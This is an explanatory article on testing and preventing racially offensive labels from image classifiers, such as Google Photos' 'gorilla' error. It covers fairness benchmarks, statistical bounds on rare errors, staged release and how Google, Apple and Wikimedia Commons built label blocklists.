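### Mug shots in the test pictures

Sometimes the problem is in the test pictures. In 2022, researchers who had trained a model to predict Instagram hashtags looked for tags it gave to one group more often than to others. On UTKFace, a collection of about 24,000 face pictures, the model gave "#mugshot" and "#prison" more often to Black people. The researchers then looked at the pictures and found that some were actual mug shots, for which "#mugshot" was correct, and that a disproportionate number of these were of Black people.

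The researchers checked again on 178,448 Instagram photographs with skin-tone ratings. This time the model gave "#mugshot" to seven people with the lightest skin type (0.0078%) and one with the darkest (0.0023%), the opposite of the first result. But eight tags are very little evidence. The percentages imply about 90,000 photographs of the lightest skin type and 43,000 of the darkest. Even if the model were equally likely to tag either group, there would be about a one-in-five chance that the darker group received at most one of the eight tags. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments are not conclusive, and they don't report a second check for "#prison".

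The second check gives good reason to doubt that the model had learned to link Black people with mug shots, but it doesn't show that the model was fair. It is also a warning to anyone who uses UTKFace to test for crime labels. Developers should look through a sample of each group's pictures before trusting a difference between groups.

These researchers compared how often the model gave each of its thousands of hashtags to each group, then read the tags with the largest differences, instead of starting from a list of harmful labels. They found "#spermbank" on pictures of children under ten, a label that nobody would have thought to put on a list. They also found "#rip" on pictures of people in their eighties. The developers had kept that word because clothes can have rips, but on Instagram it usually means "rest in peace". This kind of open search is worth copying because it is better for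 finding unexpected insults, though a fixed list is better for comparing models.

### Tests published since 2025

Recent papers have broader tests, but many of the models they test are old. *Uncovering Bias in Foundation Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the vision-language models CLIP, OWLv2, ALIGN and BridgeTower. The test used the correct labels and 15 others, which included insults such as "criminal", compliments such as "genius" and neutral words such as "person".

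The compliments and neutral words can reveal bias that a list of insults would miss. ALIGN was much more likely to label men "genius" than to label women that way. And a model that labels men "man" but often labels women just "person" treats the two groups differently without insulting anyone. The researchers rescaled each model's results to 0–100 in their main charts, so those charts can't show whether one model is more biased than another. They also used UTKFace, so some of their results for "criminal" may reflect its mug shots.

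In November 2025, Sony AI released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a test collection from a project led by Alice Xiang. It has more than 10,000 pictures, according to AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025). ETCentric's *Sony Debuts Benchmark for Measuring Computer Vision Bias* (2025) reports that the pictures show nearly 2,000 paid participants from over 80 countries.

*FHIBE*, a post about the project, reports that models tended to do better on younger and lighter-skinned people, though this varied by model and task. CLIP got people's gender wrong because of their hairstyle, and BLIP-2 disproportionately linked people of African ancestry with crime in its responses. These models also date from 2023 or earlier. Written responses like BLIP-2's need a different kind of test from labels.

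*DINOv3* (2025), which describes the successor to DINOv2, includes another of Goyal and colleagues' tests, on household objects from around the world. The model did 23% worse on pictures from low-income homes than on those from the richest. Its relative gap between Europe and Africa was just over 14%, down from more than 17% for DINOv2. Because the test covers objects such as stoves and toothbrushes, this improvement is not evidence about labels on people.

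The rates from 2021 to 2024 show which errors to look for, but a developer in 2026 can't tell whether a current model is better or worse without running the test.

### Building a test set

Developers can start with the public collections, but each has gaps, and the pictures a product classifies may be quite different. It makes sense to add pictures like those to the test.

The people in a test set should have agreed to be in it. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, the Nature paper on FHIBE, compares it with 27 other collections used in fairness tests. Most came from pictures scraped off the internet, and only four mention consent. The creators of seven well-known collections have withdrawn them, so nobody can properly repeat the tests that used them. The consent form should say that the pictures are for testing AI systems, and that some of those systems may give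 them insulting labels.

Test sets should record skin tone in more detail than "lighter" and "darker". Goyal and colleagues put Fitzpatrick types I to III in one group and IV to VI in the other, so if an error affected only type VI, the second group's error rate would understate it. Developers can instead record the full scale and group the types later, if at all. The Monk scale, which Google released in 2022, has ten tones, compared with Fitzpatrick's six. Neither scale measures race, and people judge whether a label is a racist insult by the pictured person's race rather than their skin tone, so a good test set also records how participants describe their own race, where the law allows it.

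Test results are worth breaking down by lighting, because lighting or editing may have contributed to the errors on Jacky Alciné's concert photographs and William Damien's portrait of his grandmother. The Casual Conversations dataset marks videos filmed in low light, so developers can compare dark and bright pictures of the same person. They can also add versions of each picture in black and white, with high contrast and with the app's own filters. If the label changes when only the lighting does, that suggests lighting contributed to the error.

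Children are the hardest group to include and one of the most important. Casual Conversations has only adults, so a classifier could pass a test on it and still do badly on children, the group that fared worst in OpenAI's test. FairFace includes children, but it is a collection of faces and can't replace family snapshots. A developer could ask parents for permission to use a small number of ordinary photographs, keep them separate from any training data and delete them on request.

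Most published tests use faces or cut-out figures, but people upload photos of whole scenes. A test set should therefore include groups, people far from the camera, people with their backs turned, people in costume, and people at zoos or with pets. Some animal labels on these pictures will be correct, so somebody has to check each one to see whether "dog" refers to a pet in the picture or to a person.

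The list of harmful labels should also fit the labels the product can return. Goyal and colleagues' only crime label was "prison", because they used ImageNet's labels. A product that can return "gun" or "thief" needs those on its list, and a German-language product needs "Tier" ("animal").

Goyal and colleagues warn that their tests will become unreliable if developers optimise for them. A team that fixes every error in its test set and then reports a perfect score has shown only that it can fix known errors. The team should therefore set some test pictures aside, never use them to adjust the classifier, and replace them after a few releases. Goyal and colleagues tested only one version of each model, so they also recommend training the same model several times from different random starting points. If the rate of harmful labels varies a lot between those versions, a good result for any one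 of them may be luck.

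## Estimating an error too rare to appear in a test

Margaret Mitchell warned that even a one-in-a-billion glitch will surface at Google's scale, and told The New York Times that a single such mistake is "the poisoned needle in a haystack". Google Photos had 1.5 billion monthly users and more than 9 trillion photos and videos by May 2025, according to PetaPixel's *Google Photos Turns 10, Now Hosts Over 9 Trillion Photos and Videos* (2025). An error on one item in a billion would occur about 9,000 times in a collection of that size. Simply Statistics' *Will Machine Learning and AI Ever Solve the Last Mile?* (2017) points out that the more users such a company gains, the more accurate its software has to be, because any one user can post a screenshot.

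A test on a few thousand photographs will almost certainly miss an error this rare. If the test finds no errors, though, the developer can still easily calculate a likely upper limit on the error rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose a classifier gives a harmful label to a share p of all photos of people. The chance that one random photo gets no harmful label is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent photos all get none is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a test that finds no harmful labels is the p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. At any higher rate, a test would find no harmful labels less than 5% of the time.

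Doctors have used this rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no complications.

If 10,000 independent photos produce no harmful label, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. That would still allow up to 300,000 errors in a billion photos of people. The table shows how many photos a developer must test without a harmful label to support lower rates.

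| Error rate to rule out | Clean photos needed | Errors in a billion photos at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | 100 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 1 |

Collecting 30 million photos is harder than running a classifier on them. If each photo has to show a different person who has agreed to take part, the developer needs about 15,000 times as many people as FHIBE has.

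The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. The bound doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.03%, as *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) explains for the same formula. That probability would depend on what the developer had reason to believe before the test. The bound also doesn't predict that the next test will be clean. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that at a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a test of 10,000 items comes out clean 37% of the time. At 1 in 100,000, it comes out clean 90% of the time.

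The developer also has to set the size of the test in advance. Suppose the true rate is 0.03% and the developer keeps making repairs that don't work, testing each one on 10,000 new photos. Each test has a 5% chance of finding no errors, so after 14 attempts there is about an even chance that at least one test has found none. If the developer reports only that test, the bound is meaningless.

Measuring an error rate takes far more photos than showing that the rate is below a given limit. The ISO/IEC (2021) standard for testing biometric systems, such as face recognition, gives a "rule of 30", under which a tester needs at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the observed one. If the rate is 1 in 10 million, a tester would need about 300 million photos to expect 30 errors.

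### Several photos of the same person

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* says FHIBE has 10,318 images of 1,981 people. If a classifier passed all of them, a developer who counted images would report an upper bound on the error rate of 3/10,318, or 0.03%. But photos of the same person are not independent. In Hazirbas and colleagues' test, some people got harmful predictions in every video. Counting people instead gives 3/1,981, or 0.15%, which is five times higher but much less likely to understate the error rate.

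Kaur describes a standard correction that falls between counting images and counting people. It divides the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per person and ρ measures how similar the results are across one person's images, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ten images each of 1,000 people and a ρ of 0.1, the 10,000 images count as about 5,300 independent ones. With a ρ of 1, they count as 1,000. A test with no errors gives no direct way to estimate ρ for errors, so counting people seems the better default.

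Extra photos of each person are still worth having because they add little expense and cover more conditions. ISO/IEC recommend including as many people as practical, and note that the number of people affects the confidence level more than the number of trials does.

### Photos unlike the users' own

The rule of three also assumes that the test photos are a random sample of what users will upload. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the two, a test with no errors puts no upper bound on the error rate in use. Suppose 2% of users' photos of people are taken in very dim light and the test contains only studio portraits. The classifier could mislabel every dim photo, or 20 million in every billion photos of people, and still pass. Adding more studio portraits to the test would lower the calculated bound without changing the error rate in use.

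FHIBE is better than studio portraits in this respect. Participants could submit pictures they had already taken, and the collection covers 785 camera models and six lighting conditions. But nobody in it is under 18, so finding no errors on FHIBE doesn't put an upper bound on the error rate for children.

### A separate bound for each group

The error rate in one group can be much higher than the bound calculated for everyone. Suppose a test has one photo each of 10,000 people, 500 of whom have very dark skin, and the classifier mislabels 1 in 1,000 people in that group and nobody else. The test has a 61% chance of finding no errors. The developer would then report a bound of 0.03%, although the rate for people with very dark skin is 0.1%. Calculating the bound from that group's photos alone gives the correct figure for the group, 3/500 or 0.6%. Drug-safety researchers do the same for patients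 of different ages and genders, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

Dividing FHIBE by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images per group. The rule of three is inaccurate for samples under about 30, but the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives a 95% upper bound of 28% on the error rate when a test of nine images finds no errors. It is more useful to choose a few groups before the test, based on which labels would insult whom, and recruit enough people for each.

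Reporting several bounds at once makes it more likely that at least one is too low. If ten independent bounds each have a 5% chance of being too low, there is a 40% chance that at least one is. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) suggests dividing the 5% among the bounds. For ten groups, this raises each bound from 3/n to about 5.3/n, so the upper bound from 1,000 clean photos of different people is 0.53% rather than 0.3%.

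### Near misses

So far each photo has counted only as clean or not. The classifier also gives every portrait a "gorilla" score, even when another label scores higher, and these scores show how close it came to an error.

A developer can subtract the highest raw number among the other labels from the raw number for "gorilla". If this gap is above zero, "gorilla" is the top label. Suppose a test of 10,000 portraits finds no errors, but 100 portraits have a gap above −6, ten above −4 and one above −2. The number of portraits falls to a tenth each time the threshold rises by two. If that continues, 1 portrait in 100,000 will have a gap above zero, or about 10,000 errors in a billion photos. The rule of three gives only an upper limit of 300,000.

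*Web Scale on a Budget* (2026), which uses a related method to evaluate search, compares it to estimating a hundred-year flood from the heights of recorded floods. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tested the idea on language models. They estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer, then extrapolated from the ten highest values. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. About a third of their forecasts for the single riskiest prompt were too low. No published trial seems to have applied the method to offensive image labels.

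*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that the extrapolation may badly underestimate the error rate when a kind of case is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in use. If no one in the test wears face paint, for example, the scores contain no information about it. I would therefore trust a high estimate more than a low one.

Even without a forecast, the 50 or so highest-scoring portraits for each harmful label are worth looking at. If most are backlit or show people in hats, the developer knows to photograph more people in those conditions. Errors on related labels are also near misses, so a developer who sees people labelled as dogs, as Google did, has good reason to check portraits against every other animal label.

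### Deliberately difficult photos

A developer can also oversample the conditions in which errors are most likely, such as dim light, unusual poses and faces turned away. Suppose 1% of users' portraits are very dim, and the classifier mislabels 1 in 2,000 of those. A random sample of 10,000 portraits would include about 100 dim ones, and there is a 95% chance that the classifier would mislabel none of them. In a test of 10,000 dim portraits, it would mislabel about five.

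To estimate the error rate users will experience, the developer has to weight the rate in such a test by the share of portraits that are dim. Here, 0.05% of 1% is 1 in 200,000 of all portraits. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a more elaborate version of this method for language models, repeatedly shifting its sampling towards the inputs that most often cause failures. The weighting requires a decent estimate of how common dim photos are among users. A clean result on dim portraits is also little evidence about the other 99%, which need their own test.

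### Trials with staff

The two former Google employees said Google missed the "gorilla" error because too few staff tried Photos before launch. Whether more testers would have helped depends on how common the error was and who the testers were.

If the error appeared in the libraries of 1 in 20 Black users, 59 Black testers would have had a 95% chance of finding it. With a workforce that was 2% Black, Google would have had to pick about 3,000 employees at random to include that many. If the error affected 1 in 1,000 Black users, Google would have needed about 3,000 Black testers, or 150,000 random employees, which is more people than it had. Jacky Alciné's complaint came a month after the launch, which suggests the error was not very common, though other users may have missed it or not reported it. The former employees' explanation is plausible, but simply inviting more staff to test might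 not have been enough.

Inviting testers from the groups most at risk greatly reduces the number needed, by a factor of 50 in this example. They should be volunteers, paid for their time and told what they may find. Staff trials also have an advantage over a test collection because people bring their own photo libraries, which include children, parties and bad lighting. Testers should search for "gorilla", "ape", "dog" and the other harmful labels, since a wrong label is easy to overlook in a library of 10,000 photos.

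### Staged release

After the staff trial, a developer can release the feature to a small share of users and expand only if no serious errors appear. The table applies the rule of three to the number of people reached, using Google Photos' 1.5 billion users for the last two stages. Each rate is the share of people who get a harmful label during that stage.

| Stage | People | Rate ruled out if every affected person reports it | Rate ruled out if one in ten does |
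|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,000 | 1 in 330 | 1 in 33 |
| Invited users | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 1% of users | 15 million | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| All users | 1.5 billion | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 50 million |

The last column matters because a lack of user reports is weak evidence that the error is absent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends checking any report of "zero events" for how thoroughly events were looked for, how many patients took part and for how long. A photo app needs a visible way to report a label, and the developer should allow enough time for users to come across an offensive one. The early users also have to include the groups most at risk. A release that starts in a country with few Black residents could pass every stage there, then fail when it expands elsewhere.

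The drawback of staged release is that someone sees an insulting label before the developer finds the error. Developers can reduce this harm by computing the riskiest labels in the early stages without showing them, and having people who have agreed to share their photos check the results.

Checking the results after every stage raises the problem of repeated testing again. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) offer a solution for estimating a related quantity, the chance that the next output will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The classic estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of outputs. If testers check 100,000 photos and find nine kinds of offensive label, three of them only once, the estimate is 3 in 100,000. Li and colleagues calculate an upper bound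 that stays valid however often developers check it, so they can stop testing as soon as the bound is low enough. They tried the method on simulated data and records of AI coding agents, not on image classifiers.

### What a developer can claim

After a clean run on FHIBE, a developer could truthfully say that a named version of the classifier, at a stated threshold, gave none of the listed labels to any of the 1,981 adults in 10,318 images. The developer could add that the rate is below 0.15% with 95% confidence if users and their photos are like those in the test. It could also give the bound for each group and the number of earlier runs that failed. It would not be truthful to say that the classifier does not label people as animals.

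Few companies report even the basic counts. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents for advanced AI models and found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of harmful results and trials.

A clean test is also poor support for a claim of improvement. Suppose a developer says that retraining has halved an error rate of 1 in 100,000. A test of 10,000 photos has a 90% chance of coming out clean if nothing has changed and a 95% chance if the claim is true, so a clean result barely helps to tell the two apart. For rates this low, Kaur recommends saying openly that clean tests cannot show whether the rate has improved, and naming the other evidence. Developers at a large photo service face this problem with the label "gorilla". They have to decide whether to show it without knowing how often it will be applied to a person.

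## Blocking a label and everything close to it

Developers can block a label by adding it to a blocklist, a list of labels that a system may not show, whatever their score. In 2015, Google stopped showing the label "gorilla" in Google Photos. Blocking is fast, needs no new training data, and works even when nobody knows what caused the error. But it also removes correct labels, such as "gorilla" on photographs of real gorillas, and it covers only the words that someone thought to list.

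### Where a block can sit

A developer can block a label at any stage before a user sees it. First, the network scores every label in its set. The app then stores some of those labels as tags in an index. Later, the user searches the index or opens an album the app has made from it.

| Where the block sits | What the developer does | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Label set | Deletes "gorilla" from the classifier | Similar labels, and tags from the old version |
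| Model output | Drops "gorilla" before the app stores any tags | Similar labels, old tags, and other products that use the same model |
| Stored tags | Deletes "gorilla" from the index | New photos, which can get the tag again |
| Search terms | Returns nothing when a user types "gorilla" | Other words that find the same photos, and albums the app makes by itself |
| Interface | Hides the word on the screen | Search results, exported data and other apps that read the tags |

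Blocking only the search term would not have helped Jacky Alciné, because the app had made the "gorillas" group without anyone searching for it.

For most products, it is probably best to block the label at the model's output, which keeps it off new photos, and to purge the tags already stored. Blocking the search term is a useful stopgap while the purge runs. Blocking at the output also lets the developer privately count how often the classifier would have returned the label, which is no longer possible once the label is removed from the label set.

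### What takes the deleted label's place

Suppose a classifier gives a portrait a probability of 0.60 for "gorilla", 0.20 for "chimpanzee", 0.15 for "person" and 0.05 for everything else. If the developer deletes "gorilla" from the label set without retraining, softmax divides the other labels' unchanged exponentials by a smaller sum. Their probabilities added up to 0.40 and must now add up to 1, so each grows by a factor of 1/0.40, or 2.5.

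| Label | Full label set | Without "gorilla" | Without "gorilla" and "chimpanzee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gorilla" | 0.60 | – | – |
| "chimpanzee" | 0.20 | 0.50 | – |
| "person" | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Everything else | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

The new top label is just as insulting as the old one, and its score has risen from 0.20 to 0.50 without any new evidence from the picture. Deleting a label with share p multiplies the other shares by 1/(1 − p), so they rise more when the deleted label had a higher score. If "gorilla" had scored 0.95, the factor would be 20, and a label with a share of 0.02 would end up at 0.40.

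Dropping the label from the output and leaving the other scores alone is safer. "Chimpanzee" then stays at 0.20, and a threshold of 0.30 hides it, so the portrait gets no label. This fails if the app always shows the highest remaining label, however low its score. For a top-5 list, an app that applies the block after picking the five highest labels shows only four, while an app that applies it first also shows the sixth-highest label.

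Some classifiers score each label separately, so deleting one label does not change the others' scores. A portrait that scores high for "gorilla" will often also score high for "ape", "primate" and "animal", since these labels apply to gorillas too.

Retraining without the label may not fully solve the problem either. The network no longer learns to recognise gorillas, but whatever made the portrait look like one may now count towards the next closest label. Developers have to test the network to find out which label that is.

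### How far the list should reach

Developers can find some of the neighbouring labels by repeating the deletion on test portraits. They remove "gorilla", note which label replaces it at the top, add that label to the blocklist if it is harmful, and continue until the top labels are harmless. The example above takes two rounds. A test may contain no portrait with "gorilla" as its top label, so it makes sense to use the portraits where "gorilla" came closest to the top.

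This method finds only the labels that the classifier confuses during the test, so a person should also add labels that are related in meaning to the blocked one. These include synonyms and near-synonyms, such as "silverback" (an adult male gorilla), and related species, such as orangutans and baboons.

Translations also belong on the list. The German word "Affe" covers both monkeys and apes, and the Spanish for "gorilla" is "gorila", which an exact match on the English spelling misses. If the system stores each label as a language-neutral code and translates it for display, blocking the code blocks the displayed label in every language. Search is harder because users type words, which someone has to connect to the code.

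Parent terms are the most awkward to block. In AlgorithmWatch's test of cartoon characters, Apple's software returned "Animals" and Google Vision returned "Mammals" for the darker-skinned ones. "Mammal" is biologically correct for a person, but when Kayser-Bril searched for the term in Google Images, Google seemed to apply it only to animals. A blocklist of every ape and monkey name would have let both labels through.

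The broader the blocked label, the more it limits search. Few people will miss "gorilla", but "animal" is a common search, and a photo app that can't find dogs is not very useful. So a blocklist can't include every animal label, and labels like "dog" need rules that apply only when a person may be in the picture.

### How Google and Apple widened their blocks

In 2018 a Google spokesperson confirmed to WIRED that the company had blocked the label "gorilla" in 2015 and had since blocked "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey", according to DIY Photography's *There, I fixed it*. The spokesperson said image labelling was "still early" and "nowhere near perfect".

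WIRED tested Google Photos on 40,000 images containing animals. Searches for those four words returned nothing, but the app still found baboons, gibbons and marmosets, according to a New York Magazine report in the AI Incident Database (2018). WIRED found orangutans too. The block thus covered a few words rather than primates in general, and would not have stopped the app from labelling a person "baboon". WIRED also found that a separate Google product, Cloud Vision, still returned the label "gorilla".

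By May 2023 the block was wider. When The New York Times searched a collection of 44 images in Google Photos, the app found the cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). A block is the better explanation for the missing results, because a Google spokesman said the company prevented the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape. The search alone could not rule out a failure to recognise baboons, since a collection of 44 images can hold only a few of them.

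Apple has never confirmed a block and declined to comment to The New York Times, but the evidence for one is good. In *Suggested searches in Apple Photos* (2019), an iPhone user describes searching for "gorilla" in a library that contained photos of gorillas and getting no results. In the 2023 test, Apple Photos found other animals accurately but missed most primates. The pictures it returned for "gorilla" had the word in them, such as one of a roll of Gorilla Tape.

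Apple probably blocked the visual label rather than the search term, because the app still found the photo of the tape by matching the word to text in it. If Apple had blocked the search term, the app would have returned nothing. Outsiders can sometimes work this out by comparing different ways of finding the same photo, but they can't tell whether the company deleted the label from the classifier or only from its output.

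Amazon's photo app had the opposite fault in The New York Times's test. A search for "gorilla" returned other primates along with gorillas, so someone whose portrait the software confused with any primate could also appear in the results.

### Photo search in 2026

Both companies have since changed how their photo search works, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2018 or 2023 test. Google Photos now offers Ask Photos, which uses Google's Gemini model to answer questions such as "What animals did I see on my trip last year?" In July, Mangalam (2026) reported in *Google Photos adds a quick toggle between AI and classic search* that users who have opted in can switch between Gemini's results and the classic ones on the results page.

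Shah (2026) reports in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* that some users complain that Ask Photos struggles to find a picture of a monkey at the zoo. The block on primates, if still in place, would explain this, but so might poor search in general. One user also said that Ask Photos no longer finds photos by the text in them, which a block on primates would not explain.

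Apple announced in June 2026 that it had rebuilt the search infrastructure behind Photos and other apps, according to MacRumors' *Apple Rebuilds Search Infrastructure Across Platforms* (2026). The results from 2019 and 2023 may therefore no longer apply to Photos.

The clearest recent evidence about blocking in Google Photos comes from a Reddit user, who reported that neither Ask Photos nor classic search would search for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" or "joints". Searching for "hemp" brought up the expected pictures, according to Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026). This looks like a block on search terms, since the software could still find the photos under another name. It is one user's account, and Google had not responded when the article appeared. If the account is accurate, Google's newer filter has the same kind of gap that WIRED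 found in 2018.

Longer searches make such gaps harder to close. Google's help page suggests phrases like "drinking tea by the fireplace" even for classic search, and nobody can list every phrase that describes a gorilla. According to the page, a search in quotation marks also finds exact matches in file names, captions and text within photos. A user who captions a zoo picture "gorilla" should therefore be able to find it whatever the classifier returns. This is harmless because the user chose the word.

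Anyone with a photo library can test whether the app currently blocks searches for primates. The test uses about ten clear photographs each of gorillas, baboons and chimpanzees, because a miss would mean little with only one or two. It also uses as many of pandas and kangaroos for comparison. Once the app has indexed the photographs, the user searches for each animal in both search modes, first by name in two languages and then with a description such as "large ape at the zoo". If the app finds nearly all the pandas and kangaroos but none of the primates, it is probably blocking the primates.

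### Whether a block is an acceptable answer

In its defence, Google said that the benefit of the labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm", according to PetaPixel. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, expressed the same view to The New York Times.

Blocking a label is reasonable for a rare animal because few users benefit from the label, and a larger share of its uses are insults than for a common animal. Suppose, for illustration, that a billion photos include 500 million of people and 10,000 of gorillas. A classifier that finds every gorilla and mislabels one in a million photos of people as "gorilla" will use that label 10,500 times. Of those uses, 500, or one in 21, will be on people. If the collection also has 50 million photos of dogs, and the classifier finds them all but labels 500 people "dog", only about one in 100,000 uses of that label will be on people.

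Critics say the companies have hidden the error instead of fixing it. In a May 2023 tweet reproduced by Business 2 Community, Abeba Birhane, one of the researchers who audited Tiny Images, wrote that Google and Apple had removed the animals from their categories rather than address the root cause. The Markup wrote that Google "had only patched over the problem".

The fault may still be in the model, and a developer who reuses that model in another product without its blocklist will bring the error back.

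A block also prevents outsiders from checking the classifier. If a journalist uploads 10,000 portraits to Google Photos and searches for "gorilla", an empty result shows only that the block works. The classifier underneath might have improved a great deal since 2015, or hardly at all. The block also hides the errors that would lead people to ask for an independent audit.

Google was right to block the label, but the critics are right that this was not enough. A company can hide a label from users and still measure the unfiltered model and publish the error rate for each group, or give outside auditors access to the raw scores. It could also say in advance what result would lead it to restore the label. Neither Google nor Apple seems to have done any of this. After eight years, Google said only that the risk was still too high, without quantifying it.

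Blocking a label does more harm in some other products. A blind user who depends on spoken descriptions loses more than someone who can look through their zoo pictures, and software for people who study primates would be useless without the word "gorilla".

### A public blocklist at Wikimedia Commons

The best-documented blocklist belonged to Wikimedia Commons, the collection of free images that Wikipedia draws on. From about 2020 until 2023, Commons had a tool that suggested tags for volunteers to accept or ignore. *Computer-Aided Tagging on Wikimedia Commons* (Yu and McDonald, 2026) describes how the tool worked. Google Cloud Vision labelled each image and returned a code for each concept. The tool converted that code into an identifier in Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of concepts, and displayed the concept's name in the volunteer's language.

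The blocklist was stored in a configuration file. Volunteers could not edit it, but they could propose additions on a public talk page, according to Wikimedia Commons' *Structured data/Computer-aided tagging*. This was more open than anything Google or Apple has offered, since anyone could argue that a label should be added or removed.

The list contained identifiers rather than words, so each entry worked in every language, but it did not necessarily cover related concepts. Wikidata has separate entries for the gorilla genus and each gorilla species, so a blocklist needs all of them. The table that matched Google's codes to Wikidata had about 2.1 million rows, too many for anyone to read through in search of insults. The list's maintainers could start with the obvious entries but would have to add many others after somebody had seen them.

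That made another fault more serious. Adding a label to the blocklist affected only images that the tool analysed afterwards, so older images kept their stored suggestions. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Explore ways to apply CAT blacklist updates to previously tagged images* records how the developers dealt with this in April 2020. They considered hiding blocked tags in the interface, but chose to write a short script that deleted every blocked identifier from the tables of stored suggestions. One developer estimated that the work would take about two days. A colleague ran the script on Commons on 13 April, and the team reported no problems after a week.

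The script cleaned up the old suggestions, but someone had to remember to run it each time the blocklist changed. A check in the interface would have applied to every image at once, but it would have added work to every page load. A developer could use both, or have the system run the script automatically whenever the list changes.

The script probably also left alone any tag that a volunteer had already accepted, because the tool saved accepted tags separately, with the image's other data. By February 2022, volunteers had edited nearly 342,000 files with the tool. When a team purges a label, a person should review the tags that volunteers have accepted, because deleting them all would remove correct ones.

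Human review kept bad suggestions out of the public record, but reviewers still saw them. In 72% of the files edited with the tool, the editor had also uploaded the image. If the tool had suggested an insulting label for a portrait, the photographer would often have been the first to see it.

The Wikimedia Foundation switched the tool off in September 2023 because of complaints about its tags, not because the blocklist had failed. Volunteers had complained since February 2020 that most of the tags were too vague or irrelevant.

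### When users apply the label on purpose

Some users of iNaturalist, a website where people post photographs of living things and identify each other's finds, insulted people by posting photos of them and identifying them as extinct human species such as Neanderthals. The site's staff then deleted the extinct human species from its list, according to a user in the forum thread *Human obs used for cyberbullying*.

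Other users pointed out that a bully could choose a cow or a rat instead, or type an insult in the comments. One thought monkeys and apes could be more offensive than any extinct human. The deletion also had a drawback. A user who looked through the records found that every extinct human species except Neanderthals had at least a handful of observations that were neither obvious jokes nor museum pieces.

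Parent terms caused trouble here too. In another thread, *Human Observations in Schools*, users discussed a photo of a person that someone had identified as "Apes and Old World Monkeys". Biologists include humans in that group, so the label is technically accurate, but the user who wrote about it was sure it was an insult. The user thought the site already had ways to deal with such posts, and that part of the problem was that curators were closing complaints when they should have been hiding the content.

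The objectors seem to have the better argument. A classifier has no intentions, so if "gorilla" is blocked, it won't deliberately substitute another insult. But where people choose the labels, a bully will switch to another word, so quick moderation matters more than blocking a few words. The Neanderthal deletion may still have stopped some schoolchildren who were copying a joke, but nobody in these threads gives figures.

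### Exclusion filters for customers of cloud services

A developer who buys labels from a cloud service can't change the classifier, but can filter the labels it returns. Amazon's Rekognition, for example, lets a customer list labels or whole categories to leave out of the results. If a service has no such option, the customer can remove the labels in their own code.

Customers should not assume that the provider has blocked such labels for them. Cloud Vision, for example, returned the label "gorilla" in 2018. Customers also have to keep the filter working. If it must be included in each request, a programmer who adds a new feature can easily leave it out. The provider may also add or rename labels in an update, and an old blocklist will not contain the new names.

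A list of permitted labels avoids some of these problems, and Rekognition also accepts one. A furniture shop that tags customers' photos of their living rooms might need 200 labels, none of them an animal. If the provider adds a new word for an ape, the shop's list excludes it automatically. The worst likely failure is that the shop won't get a useful new label for a sofa until somebody adds it to the list. A general photo app needs too many labels for this to be practical, but many businesses that buy image labels don't run such an app.

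### After a user reports a label

In the article PetaPixel published, William Damien, whose grandmother's portrait came up under "dog", asked Apple for a way to tell the phone that a result was wrong and an option to send the picture to Apple to help improve its software. Developers need both, because the first removes the insult for that user immediately and the second lets them find out what happened.

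The developer next tries to reproduce the error. With the user's permission, the developer should get the original file, because a screenshot has a different size and may have lost the edits or lighting that mattered. It also helps to know the app version, the language and whether the label appeared in a search, an album or a caption. The developer then runs the file through the model that produced the tag, which may not be the current one, and looks at the raw scores before any filter. The report should stay open even if the error doesn't recur, because the label may be a tag that has been in the index for years.

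When a label is as insulting as "gorilla", the developer should block it within hours and investigate afterwards. Users lose very little when a rare animal's label is temporarily blocked. The raw scores for the reported photo show which labels the classifier would give next, and the developer can delete these one at a time, as in the chimpanzee example, until the top label is harmless. The developer can also test brighter and darker versions of the photo. The first block should be wide and cover every language the product supports, because restoring a label such as "marmoset" later is easier than apologising for a second offensive result.

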